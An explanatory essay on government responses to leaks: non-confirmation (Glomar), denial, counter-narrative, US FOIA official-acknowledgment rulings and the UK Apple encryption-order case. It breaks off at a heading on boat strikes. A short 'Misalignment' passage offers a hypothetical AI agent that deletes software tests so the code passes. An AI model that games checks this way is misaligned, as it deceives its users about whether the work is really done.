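# Official denial, non-confirmation and counter-narrative as government responses to leaks

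## What a leak shows and what a government can dispute

When secret government records leak to the press, officials can refuse to confirm that the records exist, deny the story, accept it but dispute its meaning, attack the person who released the records, or call the records fake. Which response will work depends a good deal on what the leaked material establishes, which is often less than the first headlines suggest.

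### Classified information and the people who release it

Classification is the procedure by which a government marks information as secret and limits who may see it. American presidents have set the rules by executive order since 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), a legal guide for members of Congress. The order in force at the time of that guide came from President Barack Obama (2009), in *Classified National Security Information*. Under it an official may classify something only if four conditions hold:

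- The official holds the specific power to classify.
- The government owns, produced or controls the information.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, and foreign relations.
- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that one could reasonably expect from its release.

Officials set the classification level by how much damage they expect disclosure to cause. "Confidential" means damage, "Secret" means serious damage, and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, officials must leave it unclassified. Classification usually expires after ten years, and after 25 at most, with exceptions for material such as the identities of human sources.

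An unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, and this rule explains much of the awkwardness in how officials respond to leaks. A document published in newspapers can still be Top Secret, so an official who has no authority to release it is no freer to discuss it than before the leak.

A leak is a disclosure of secret or confidential information to the public or press without authorisation. An authorised disclosure comes from someone with the power to make it and, in the clearest cases, such as a speech, press release or declassified file, carries an official name. Many disclosures fall between the two. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2013) describes a spectrum. At one end is the "plant", a secret that the president or a close aide gives a journalist anonymously because publication suits them. At the other is the low-level employee who steals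 documents and hands them over. Most anonymous disclosures fall in the middle, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". For example, an agency may let a senior official talk to reporters without anyone clearing her particular remarks.

Pozen counted roughly a dozen American prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917, eight of them under Obama. Pozen thinks the usual explanation, that leakers are hard to catch and convict, is only part of the reason there were so few. If the government punished every real leak, readers would conclude that any leaks that still appeared were planted, and the White House would lose a useful way to release information without being identified as the source. The argument is partly conjecture about motives, but it fits the record of administrations that condemned leaks and rarely punished them.

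A whistleblower is an insider who discloses what they believe is wrongdoing or danger. The same person can also be a leaker, since that word refers to the route the information took. American law protects far fewer people than the everyday meaning of "whistleblower" covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2024) sets out the approved route for intelligence staff, which runs through an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) to the intelligence committees of Congress. The protections do not cover anyone who gives classified information to the media. The intelligence agencies' own guidance, *An overview of whistleblowing and whistleblower protections*, likewise describes lawful whistleblowing as getting the right information to the right people.

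Prosecutors treat a person who reveals real lawbreaking to a newspaper as a suspect, even if readers see a whistleblower. No defendant has been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified the leak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*. The approved route for reporting wrongdoing also had weaknesses. Intelligence staff got their first specific protection against reprisals only in 2012, and Congress did not legislate to close perceived gaps for contractors until early 2018.

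### The phone-records disclosure of 2013

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), a US electronic intelligence agency, gave classified documents to journalists. The British newspaper the *Guardian* ran its first story from them on June 5, revealing that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. These records were metadata, which showed the numbers involved in each call and its date, time and length, but not its content. The government relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) obtain business records relevant to an investigation, and a secret court had approved the collection under that section since 2006. Officials soon confirmed the programme. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, published its *Report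 on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board concluded that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the programme. It also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. According to *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014), a notice from the privacy group EPIC, all five members agreed that the programme had not proved useful in identifying unknown terrorists, but only a majority rejected its legal basis.

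### Five points of dispute

A reader who accepts a leak accepts that the matter exists, that the claims about it are true, that they mean what the leaker or the newspaper thinks they mean, that the source deserves trust, and that the document is real. An official reply can dispute any of these. The replies in the table are invented examples of how each response might have sounded in June 2013.

| What the reply disputes | Response | Invented reply |
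|---|---|---|
| Whether the matter exists | Non-confirmation | "We can neither confirm nor deny that there is such a programme." |
| Whether the claim is true | Denial or non-denial denial | "We do not collect the phone records of millions of Americans." |
| What it means | Counter-narrative | "Judges approve this, and nobody listens to your calls." |
| Who disclosed it | Attack on the leaker | "This man broke his word and helped our enemies." |
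| Whether the document is genuine | Claim of forgery | "That court order is a fabrication." |

Non-confirmation is a refusal to say whether a claim is true or a record exists. Agencies can also use it to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA), where lawyers call it a Glomar response. It contains no claim about the facts, so no later document can prove it false. It works only if everyone authorised to speak keeps to it. Once officials had confirmed the phone-records programme, the government could no longer refuse to say whether it existed.

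A denial is riskier because evidence can overturn it, as it did the 2013 Senate testimony of James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence. A non-denial denial lowers the risk because it sounds like a denial but does not contradict the allegation. First reports often make this easy by getting some detail wrong. The early stories of 2013 also described a second NSA programme, which collected the content of foreigners' communications, and called it PRISM. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, PRISM was the database that held those communications. An official could have truthfully said that the NSA ran no collection programme called PRISM, and most listeners would have wrongly concluded that the reported programme did not exist.

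In a counter-narrative, the government accepts some of the leaked facts but changes what they seem to mean or whom they discredit. This is harder to answer than a flat denial because every sentence in it may be true. The NSA's phone records contained no conversations, and a court had approved their collection, but neither fact settled whether the programme was lawful or intrusive. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought that years of calling records, once combined and searched by computer, could expose intimate details of a person's life, and that the programme bore almost no resemblance to what Section 215 describes. Newspaper readers had only the leaked order and the government's assurances to go on, whereas the board had about seven months and access to classified briefings and court opinions, and its members still split on the law.

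Attacking the leaker does not change what a leaked document says. If the document is a court order, the leaker's motives have no bearing on what the judge signed. Motives matter more when the leak is a person's account of what they saw, because the evidence then depends partly on the witness's honesty. Motives can also affect which documents a leaker chooses to release.

The last response is to dispute whether a document is genuine and unaltered. Sometimes the government is right that the document is a forgery, but it can also call a genuine document fake and benefit from the public's knowledge that fakes exist. This benefit is known as the liar's dividend. A false claim of forgery is hardest to sustain when other people hold copies. The phone-records orders had gone to telephone companies as well as to the NSA, so the companies would also have had to stay silent for such a claim to work.

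Officials often combine these responses, though some combinations work badly. For example, prosecuting someone for leaking a secret document makes it very hard to keep calling the document a forgery.

Research on political violence has produced a similar list. *When repression backfires* lists five methods that perpetrators use to reduce public outrage, in a discussion of a massacre during Indonesia's occupation of East Timor: cover-up, devaluation of the targets, reinterpretation of events, official channels that give an appearance of justice, and intimidation. Devaluation corresponds to attacking the leaker, and reinterpretation covers both denial and counter-narrative. Official channels and intimidation have no counterpart among the five points because they are actions, not claims about the evidence. They still affect the outcome, for example when a witness is too frightened to come forward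 and authenticate the leaked material.

### Reasons for silence, and the objection to them

Governments have serious reasons not to discuss leaks, even accurate ones. Confirming a report can show an adversary which of its communications can be intercepted, or help it identify informants in its ranks, who may be killed as a result. Foreign governments that cooperate in private may stop if the cooperation is officially acknowledged, and under Obama's order any unauthorised release of their information is presumed to cause damage.

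In 2012 American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported on a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) programme of drone strikes in Yemen and said that the Yemeni government had consented. Pozen uses this case to show why the difference between a leak and a confirmation matters, assuming for the sake of argument that the White House had approved the disclosures. The public then learns roughly what is going on, while Washington keeps any promise it made not to name Yemen's leaders officially as partners. Such official acknowledgment could cause those leaders political trouble at home. This is a respectable reason for official silence, but the silence also makes it harder for outside groups to press for the legal standards behind the strikes or for estimates of civilian deaths.

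Critics of official secrecy object that the same words that protect an informant can also protect an official who has blundered or broken the law, and nobody outside can tell which is happening. Obama's order bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment, but enforcement rests mostly with the executive branch itself. People with authorised access may challenge a classification, and the head of the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, can order the release of wrongly classified material. Pozen reports that, as of 2013, no court had ever accepted improper classification as a defence for a leaker.

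In 1975 a Senate investigation, the Church Committee, examined the CIA's doctrine of "plausible denial", under which planners arranged covert operations so that the government could disclaim them. The committee found that the doctrine, which began as a way to protect the country and its operatives, had expanded to mask decisions by the president and senior staff.

The phone-records programme supports a milder version of the objection. The board saw no evidence of bad faith or misconduct by the officials involved, but secrecy did keep a doubtful reading of the law from anyone who might have argued against it. The secret court first approved the collection under Section 215 in May 2006, after hearing only the government's side, and no judge wrote an opinion explaining the legal reasoning until August 2013, nearly three months after the *Guardian*'s article. The board also noticed that the government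 was later open almost entirely about programmes that had already leaked. Officials evidently could describe those programmes in public without the harm that secrecy was supposed to prevent, or judged the remaining harm acceptable, but they did so only after the leaks.

### Misalignment

Leaks can also concern the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent asked to fix a piece of software so that it passes its tests might delete the tests. Evidence of misalignment is usually in a company's internal logs, but governments have also begun to test AI systems in secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of June 2026, directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber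 capabilities. Those tests concern what a system can do rather than whether it does things nobody asked for.

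## How "neither confirm nor deny" works

The Glomar response takes its name from the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor. The submarine, which carried nuclear missiles, had sunk in March 1968. The Soviet military searched for months without finding it, but American intelligence located the wreck. To hide the salvage, the CIA had the billionaire Howard Hughes announce the ship as one that would collect minerals from the seabed, according to *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the Office of Government Information Services, the federal office that helps settle FOIA disputes. The ship began work in June 1974.

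A burglary exposed the project when thieves burned their way into a Hughes safe that held a document describing it. A garbled version of the story reached the *Los Angeles Times* in February 1975. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, and other officials then briefed editors on the operation in exchange for promises not to publish until someone else did. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the three major television networks were among those that agreed. On March 18 the columnist Jack Anderson broke the story and the others followed. The White House took Colby's advice to say nothing, according to Unredacted (2012), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

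Three days after Anderson's story, Harriet Phillippi, a Washington correspondent for *Rolling Stone*, sent the CIA a FOIA request. She asked for records of the CIA's attempts to talk journalists out of publishing, not for information about the submarine. The CIA refused to say whether it had any such records, and when it rejected her appeal on May 21 it wrote that US government involvement in the matter could "neither be confirmed nor denied". By then, editors at many news organisations had heard about the project from Colby or his colleagues.

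The archivist David Langbart's *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer* traces the idea to June 1878, when Secretary of State William Evarts ordered his staff to give outsiders neither affirmative nor negative replies about the State Department's business. In 1911, the Boston and Maine Railroad told the *Boston Globe* that it would "neither confirm nor deny" reports about its plans. In 1975, by contrast, Phillippi had a statutory right to the records unless an exemption applied, so she could take the refusal to court.

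### What the appeals court decided

The trial judge read two sealed affidavits from the government and ruled for the CIA in December 1975. On appeal, Phillippi objected that the CIA had defended its refusal in secret, which left her with nothing to argue against. She did not argue that an agency could never refuse to confirm or deny.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit largely agreed with Phillippi in *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976). The majority reasoned that if an agency will not say whether it has any records, a judge has no documents to inspect and may have to rely on classified affidavits that the requester never sees. Before the judge does so, the agency must file a public affidavit explaining its refusal in as much detail as possible, and the requester must have a chance to test the explanation. One judge dissented because he thought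 a separate statute excused the CIA from giving any explanation.

In 1976 the court reversed the ruling and sent the case back. It decided only how the CIA had to defend its position, though later accounts, including Unredacted's, often say that it upheld the position.

The CIA never won on that point. The government had already disclosed in a Los Angeles tax case that it owned the ship, and in May 1977 the new Carter administration dropped the refusal. It acknowledged that the CIA was responsible for the project and had lobbied the press, and that the agency held 154 documents of the kind Phillippi wanted. It released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld four. Phillippi kept fighting for the deleted passages but lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Phillippi v. Cent. Intelligence Agency* (1981). In the case that gave the Glomar response its name, the CIA kept up the response for only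 about two years. It protected the sensitive details for longer by the ordinary method of admitting that documents existed and redacting parts of them.

### From request to ruling

A modern Glomar response goes through roughly these steps:

1. Someone requests records. Normally the agency searches for them, removes whatever an exemption protects and releases the rest. Even if it releases nothing, its reply confirms that the records exist.
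2. The agency decides whether an exemption covers the bare fact that the records exist. Obama's classification order, for example, allows a refusal to confirm or deny when that fact is itself a classified one.
3. If an exemption applies, the agency usually skips the search and sends a refusal that names the exemption. Exemption 1 covers classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as intelligence sources and methods under the National Security Act of 1947. Exemptions 6 and 7(C) cover personal privacy. When only some of the records are sensitive, the agency splits the request and answers normally about the rest.
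4. The requester can appeal within the agency. It helps to have evidence that the agency has officially acknowledged the records or, in privacy cases, a waiver from the person concerned or proof that the person is dead.
5. The requester can sue. The agency must then file the public affidavit that the 1976 ruling requires, and the judge may read a classified one in private if the public version does not settle the matter.
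6. If the requester wins, the agency has to review the records, but it can still withhold all of them under the ordinary exemptions.

Since the agency usually skips the search, the official who signs the refusal may not know whether there is anything to find.

Judges rarely overrule these refusals. *Glomar*, a legal guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which helps journalists in court, describes a high level of deference to agencies. When one court upheld the CIA's refusal to say whether it had certain records on drones, it asked whether the agency's judgment about the harm met a test of "reasonableness, good faith, specificity, and plausibility", rather than whether the court fully agreed with it. Another court let the CIA refuse to say whether it had records on a particular foreign national. Confirming that it had them might have exposed an intelligence source or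 a target, while denying it might have revealed to a foreign government that the CIA had missed someone.

Courts have good reason for this deference, since judges are poorly placed to predict what a foreign intelligence service could infer from a given fact. But a requester then has to rebut a prediction about harm without knowing the facts behind it. The public affidavit was supposed to reduce that disadvantage, but an agency can write a plausible one that gives very little information.

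### Why the answer has to be the same every time

A refusal protects a secret only if the agency also refuses when it has nothing to hide. If the CIA answered "no" whenever it had no records and refused to answer only when it had some, requesters would soon read every refusal as a "yes". The judges made a similar argument on the CIA's behalf in 1981, saying that if the agency treated true stories about its operations differently from false ones, foreign governments could work out which were true.

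An agency that is inconsistent about refusing to confirm or deny that it has records can reveal whether they exist. Suppose that, before the agency replies, there is a 30% chance that it has the records. If it always refuses, 30 of every 100 refusals in such cases will concern real records, so a requester who receives one should still put the chance at 30%.

Now suppose the agency refuses in all 30 cases where records exist but in only 20% of the other 70, and truthfully says "we have none" in the rest. It sends 44 refusals (30 plus 14), and 30 of them concern real records, so a refusal raises the chance that records exist from 30% to about 68%.

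The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Call the starting chance *p*, the share of refusals when records exist *a*, and the share of refusals when they do not exist *b*:

chance after a refusal = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

When *a* and *b* are equal they cancel out, and the chance stays at *p*.

The same rule limits what an agency can achieve after a leak. Suppose newspapers publish a convincing document, and readers now think it 90% likely that the secret programme exists. If the agency refuses consistently, readers stay at 90%, because the refusal gives them neither certainty nor a reason to doubt. If it follows the inconsistent policy above, they move to about 98%. To bring readers down to 50%, the agency would have to refuse nine times as often when there was no programme as when there was one. It could do that only by openly admitting, or falsely denying, at least eight of every nine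 real programmes. An agency that wanted to keep secrets would not admit them, and falsely denying them would no longer be non-confirmation.

These calculations assume that people know the agency's policy and trust officials to stick to it. That trust is hardest to earn when a story is false and damaging, because officials then have a strong reason to deny it. If a government denies one false story, its next silence becomes more revealing. To stay consistent, officials must therefore sometimes let a false story stand when they could easily correct it.

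Agencies sometimes confirm by mistake what they have refused to confirm or deny. Unredacted reported that the NSA refused to tell the reporter Jason Leopold whether DISHFIRE, an operation that captured text messages, existed. The agency then confirmed the operation in a second letter, sent to turn down his request for faster handling.

Even if a consistent refusal leaves belief at 90%, a government can have reasons to refuse. One is diplomatic, as with the drone strikes in Yemen. The 1981 ruling cites what happened after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev already knew about the flights, but by his own account he cancelled a summit with President Eisenhower because Eisenhower had publicly admitted approving the mission. The judges thought the Soviets might react the same way to official confirmation of the submarine salvage.

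The judges' other reason was more speculative. They suggested that the CIA might have prepared the submarine story in advance as a fallback cover for some third purpose, then spread it once the mining story collapsed. In their view the CIA might still have had a good deal to protect, and if it had nothing, that fact "itself may be worth hiding". The CIA's internal history of the project, which the National Security Archive later obtained through FOIA, describes a submarine salvage. The judges could not have known that in 1981, but their reasoning would justify silence about almost any operation, however well known.

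### Who uses it, and whether it has spread too far

Agencies generally do not publish figures on their Glomar responses. In the summer of 2022, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press set out to count them by sending FOIA requests to every federal department, agency and component, hundreds in all. It asked for refusal letters from fiscal years 2017 to 2021 that contained typical Glomar phrases, or for yearly totals and the exemptions cited. The committee's *We FOIA’d every federal agency for their ‘Glomar’ responses* presents the results from replies received by mid-January 2024.

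Nearly 300 agencies and components supplied data, and just over a third of them had issued at least one Glomar response over the five years. Together they issued more than 5,000. The NSA accounted for more than 2,700, followed by the Air Force's Office of Special Investigations (608), the US Marshals Service (282) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (202).

The NSA cited only Exemptions 1 and 3. The other agencies cited Exemption 7, which covers law enforcement records, in 79% of their refusals and Exemption 6, which covers personal privacy, in 66%. Many refusals cited more than one, so the shares overlap. Outside the NSA, then, a typical Glomar response is more likely to be about whether a named person appears in an investigator's files than about spying.

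The survey has large gaps. The CIA and the State Department had not given substantive answers. The FBI refused, saying the request would require it to create records and conduct research. The Drug Enforcement Administration and several parts of the Department of Homeland Security also refused. The true total must therefore be higher than 5,000, and the NSA's share is probably lower than the survey suggests. The Reporters Committee also counted "neither confirm nor deny" responses without judging whether each was justified.

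The "neither confirm nor deny" response is easiest to defend when it protects someone's privacy. If a reporter asks the FBI for its file on a teacher whom nobody has publicly accused of anything, replying that the file exists but cannot be released already reveals the damaging fact that the FBI has one. Even groups that litigate against the practice accept that it is sometimes right. The ACLU of D.C.'s *CONNELL V. CIA*, about a lawsuit accusing the CIA of misusing the response, concedes that disclosing whether records exist can reveal facts the government is entitled to keep secret.

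Critics object that agencies now use the response well beyond such cases. MuckRock, a site that helps people file records requests, notes that it has spread to less secretive bodies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal immigration service. The spread alone is weak evidence of abuse, since health and immigration agencies also hold files on private individuals.

Phillippi's own case is better evidence for the critics. For two years the government argued that it could not safely say whether any such records existed. When it dropped that position, it released 150 of the 154 documents in whole or in part. A requester who gets an ordinary denial learns that there are records to contest and can usually demand in court an index giving the reason for withholding each document, but a requester who gets a Glomar response has neither advantage.

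### The British policy and the order to Apple

British ministers also use "neither confirm nor deny" as a general policy, when answering journalists and members of Parliament as well as in court. In *The Ticker Tape*, the legal scholars Keenan and Basri (2026) stress that it is a policy and not a law, and trace its use for intercepted communications to the nineteenth century. Their explanation of why it must be applied consistently matches the American one.

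British judges have usually worked around the policy. After the Snowden leaks, campaigners brought cases to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal heard the legal arguments in public on "assumed facts", with both sides arguing as if the alleged programmes existed. It then applied its conclusions to the real facts in private. This let the government defend a programme in court without confirming that it existed.

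A dispute with Apple showed where the policy can fail. In January 2025 the Home Office served the company with a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to hand over data when the authorities have a warrant. The order affected Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices so that Apple cannot read what they store. British law forbids a company to reveal such an order without permission. On February 7 the *Washington Post* revealed it, and *The Times* reported that "Home Office sources" had confirmed the story. Apple withdrew the setting from Britain and took the government to the tribunal.

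In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the Home Office first asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to conceal the existence of the case and keep the hearing off the public list. The judges refused, calling a hearing held entirely in secret "a truly extraordinary step". They named the parties and the general subject, but added that nobody should take their ruling as a sign that the press reports were accurate or inaccurate, so the "neither confirm nor deny" policy was still intact at that stage.

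Apple's first claim ended in October 2025, days after disclosures that the Home Office had issued a new order covering only British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple sued again in July 2026, and the Home Office again argued that confirming that any order existed would damage national security. Its evidence was that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" its existence.

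The record did not support this. The judgment of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) lists newspaper articles that quoted British officials on the dispute, and a letter from two members of the US Congress saying that the British government had allowed Apple to brief the American vice president and attorney general. The Home Office replied that it had investigated the leaks and found no government source, but gave no details. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings. On November 19, 2026, the judges confirmed the order themselves, writing that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" about it.

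British judges normally defer to ministers on national security about as much as American judges defer to the CIA. The tribunal had said in 2025 that it must accept the Home Secretary's view unless that view was irrational or legally flawed. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains why the policy failed despite this deference. Judges need to respect the government's assessment only as far as they have confidence in it, and the Home Office had not assessed whether the disclosures of April 2025 caused harm. Keenan and Basri cite another 2025 case, in which the Security Service had given a court false evidence and the judges held that anyone relying on "neither confirm nor deny" must tell the court about any arguable departure from it.

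An American judge would probably have ignored the anonymous briefings, because under FOIA only a documented official disclosure counts as an acknowledgment. The British judges looked at how the government had behaved and asked what the refusal still protected, which by late 2026 was very little. In the worked example's terms, belief was close to 100%, and a refusal could not lower it. Silence might have spared Khrushchev embarrassment, but it could not do the same for an ally here. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, had announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, in a post that drew more than three million views.

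The ruling is narrow, because the contents of the order remain secret for now and the tribunal will not decide whether the order is lawful until after a hearing that the parties expect in the first half of 2027. But according to Keenan and Basri, no court had ever before publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

Ministers had defended their silence as a long-standing position of successive governments. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports the argument of Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer at Royal Holloway, University of London, that an order that can remove an encryption service from millions of people is unlike a live operation and should not get the same protection. Tim Stevens, a security researcher at King's College London, had made the more practical objection that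 a government that never comments loses control of the story once the details come out. On the evening of the ruling, a government spokesperson openly defended the order, saying that it only required Apple to keep an existing ability to help the police and that strict safeguards applied. Ministers had not made that argument for almost two years, while unnamed officials and American politicians described the order instead.

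## Why a published leak does not count as official confirmation

In American FOIA cases, only an official acknowledgment ends an agency's right to refuse to confirm or deny that it has records. The acknowledgment must come from the agency itself, or from someone entitled to speak for it, and be specific enough to settle the question. A leaked document does not qualify, however convincing it is, and neither does a report by another part of the government.

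### The three-part test

The usual wording of the test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency*, a 1990 ruling about the disappearance of Jesús de Galíndez, a critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo. The requester must point to an earlier disclosure that meets three conditions:

1. It matches the information the requester wants.
2. It is as specific as that information.
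3. The agency made it public through "an official and documented disclosure".

The court first applied this test to a Glomar response in 2007. Paul Wolf, a historical researcher, had asked the CIA for its records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician whose assassination in April 1948 set off riots in Bogotá. Judge Henderson (2007), in *Paul Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency*, accepted that the CIA could normally refuse to say whether it had a file on a foreigner, even one dead for half a century. But in 1948 the agency's director had read aloud from dispatches about Gaitán when he answered the charge before Congress that the CIA had failed to foresee the riots. The CIA therefore had to admit that those dispatches existed, though it could still refuse to say whether it had any others.

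Many requests for records fail because the wrong person made the disclosure. In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Eight days later a State Department spokesman told reporters that the United States "had no advanced knowledge" of his disappearance. Two press freedom groups asked four intelligence agencies for any records about their duty to warn Khashoggi, which would have applied if they had known of a threat to his life. All four refused to confirm or deny that they had any.

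The Committee to Protect Journalists argued that the State Department spokesman had already given the answer, because agencies that knew nothing could have no such records. In *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Judge Katsas (2021) assumed that the statement was specific enough and matched the request, but ruled that the State Department cannot speak for the CIA. Only an agency itself, its parent department or the president can make an acknowledgment that binds the agency. Otherwise, Katsas reasoned, every department with an intelligence office could make acknowledgments for the others.

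The rule can produce odd results. The Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employment records, had acknowledged that a man living in Chile once worked for the CIA. The D.C. Circuit (1999) still let the CIA refuse to say whether it had his personnel file. The judges thought an admission by the CIA could cause more trouble with Chile than a statement by a personnel office, because the office might be mistaken.

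Press coverage counts for even less as official confirmation. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) describes the group's own failed attempt to get records about a partnership between Google and the NSA. The judges found no official acknowledgment of the partnership, despite widespread news reports about it.

### A Senate report that did not bind the CIA

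In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a redacted summary of its investigation into the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The committee wrote that 14 prisoners the CIA had moved to the US base at Guantanamo Bay in September 2006 "remained under the operational control of the CIA". The CIA had commented on drafts of the summary and taken part in declassifying it.

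James Connell, a lawyer for one of the prisoners, asked the CIA in May 2017 for records about this control. He later narrowed the request to one part of the base, Camp 7, over five months. The CIA took more than three years to reply. It searched only records it had already released or reviewed for possible release, and found three. It eventually gave Connell two of them with redactions, and refused to confirm or deny that it had any others.

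In *James Connell, III v. CIA* (2024), Judge Garcia ruled for the agency. None of Connell's three main pieces of evidence was both official and a match for his request.

| Evidence | Did the CIA make the disclosure? | Did it show CIA control of Camp 7? |
|---|---|---|
| The Senate committee's summary | No | It said the CIA kept "operational control" of the prisoners |
| A CIA memo for its director's visit in December 2006 | Yes | No. It said the CIA wanted to help the Defense Department with military trials |
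| An agreement between the CIA and the Defense Department | Yes | No. It gave the Secretary of Defense exclusive control of the prisoners |

Connell also argued that even if outside statements could not count as an acknowledgment, they could still show that the CIA had no secret left to protect. He pointed to testimony from the camp's commander and findings by a military judge, among other material. Garcia called this an "end-run" around the acknowledgment rule. The judges' reason for the rule is that people may think an outside source is mistaken, whereas confirmation by the agency "would remove any lingering doubts".

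Suppose a Senate report leaves a foreign intelligence service 95% sure of something. Confirmation by the CIA would make the service nearly 100% sure. The courts treat the remaining doubt as worth protecting, and they do not ask how much of it there is in a given case. Garcia wrote that the rule "has never turned on the perceived credibility of the other speaker".

There are good practical reasons for such a rigid rule. Judges can't reliably estimate how sure a foreign government already is, and a looser rule would let officials with no responsibility for intelligence give away the CIA's secrets. The drawback is that the rule applies even when hardly anyone still doubts the fact being withheld. Connell's case is an imperfect example of this, because the CIA's agreement with the Defense Department seemed to contradict the Senate's phrase, which gave an outsider some reason to wonder who ran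 the camp.

Connell's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling because it told judges to ignore all evidence from outside the agency. The court declined to hear the case on June 30, 2025, according to the ACLU of D.C. The law is still not quite uniform, because in 2016 the federal appeals court in New York treated FBI disclosures as relevant to whether a CIA refusal was justified, an approach that Garcia rejected.

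### Statements by a president or a CIA director

Officials who can speak for an agency may undermine its refusal to confirm or deny that it has records, even if they don't mention a document. In January 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about drone killings. The CIA answered that admitting it had such records would reveal that it "at least has an intelligence interest in drone strikes".

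By the time an appeals court ruled, three officials had publicly discussed the drone strikes. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, had told an audience in 2009 that the operations in Pakistan were "very precise" and "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leadership. In January 2012 President Obama answered a question about the strikes in a live internet interview. Three months later his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, acknowledged them in a speech and described how the White House used intelligence to decide on them.

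None of the officials had said that the CIA flew the drones or held documents about them. But in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), Judge Garland could not believe that an intelligence agency had no interest in drone strikes, or that Panetta had vouched for their precision without reading anything about them. He wrote that the CIA wanted the courts to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

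The ACLU won less than this language suggests. The court sent the case back for an index or other description of the CIA's documents, according to *ACLU v. CIA*, the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling. The CIA then admitted it had records but refused to say how many or to list them.

A statement by President Donald Trump did not count as official confirmation of a leak. In July 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that he had ended a secret CIA programme to arm rebels in Syria. Five days later Trump wrote on Twitter that the paper had "fabricated the facts on my ending massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments" to the rebels. The *New York Times* asked the CIA for its records on the programme, and the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any.

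In *The New York Times v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Judge Walker (2020) upheld the refusal for a divided court. The majority thought Trump might have meant that he had ended real payments, or might have been repeating claims he thought the *Post* had invented. He also had not mentioned the CIA. The *Times* also argued that a president, who has supreme authority over classification, declassifies a fact by stating it. The majority replied that even a president must follow a procedure to declassify something, and that they knew of no legal authority for doing so by accident.

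Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented, and his reading of what Trump meant was more convincing. The *Post* had never called the payments massive, dangerous or wasteful. Those were Trump's own words, and calling payments wasteful implies that they were made. The next day Trump told the *Wall Street Journal* that "a lot of al-Qaeda we're giving these weapons to".

Katzmann also thought that the majority had misused the idea of lingering doubts. The judges had taken it from the case of Valerie Plame Wilson, a former CIA officer who wanted to publish her dates of service. The CIA had stated the dates in a letter to her, and a member of Congress had put the letter in the *Congressional Record*, but the court ruled that the dates were still secret. The doubt in her case was whether information from an unofficial source was accurate. Nobody could doubt that Trump was in a position to know about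 the Syrian payments, so the only question was what he meant. In 2019, a trial judge in Washington had read the same tweet as an acknowledgment, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2021.

The drone and Syria cases differ partly because the statements about drones were clearer and more numerous, and partly because the CIA defended its refusals differently. In the drone case, it said it needed to hide its interest in the subject, but officials had already made that interest obvious. In the Syria case, it said an answer could also reveal whether the United States had used covert action and what its foreign policy goals were. An agency that lists several harms is harder to defeat in court because public statements are unlikely to cover them all.

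### The memo on the boat strikes

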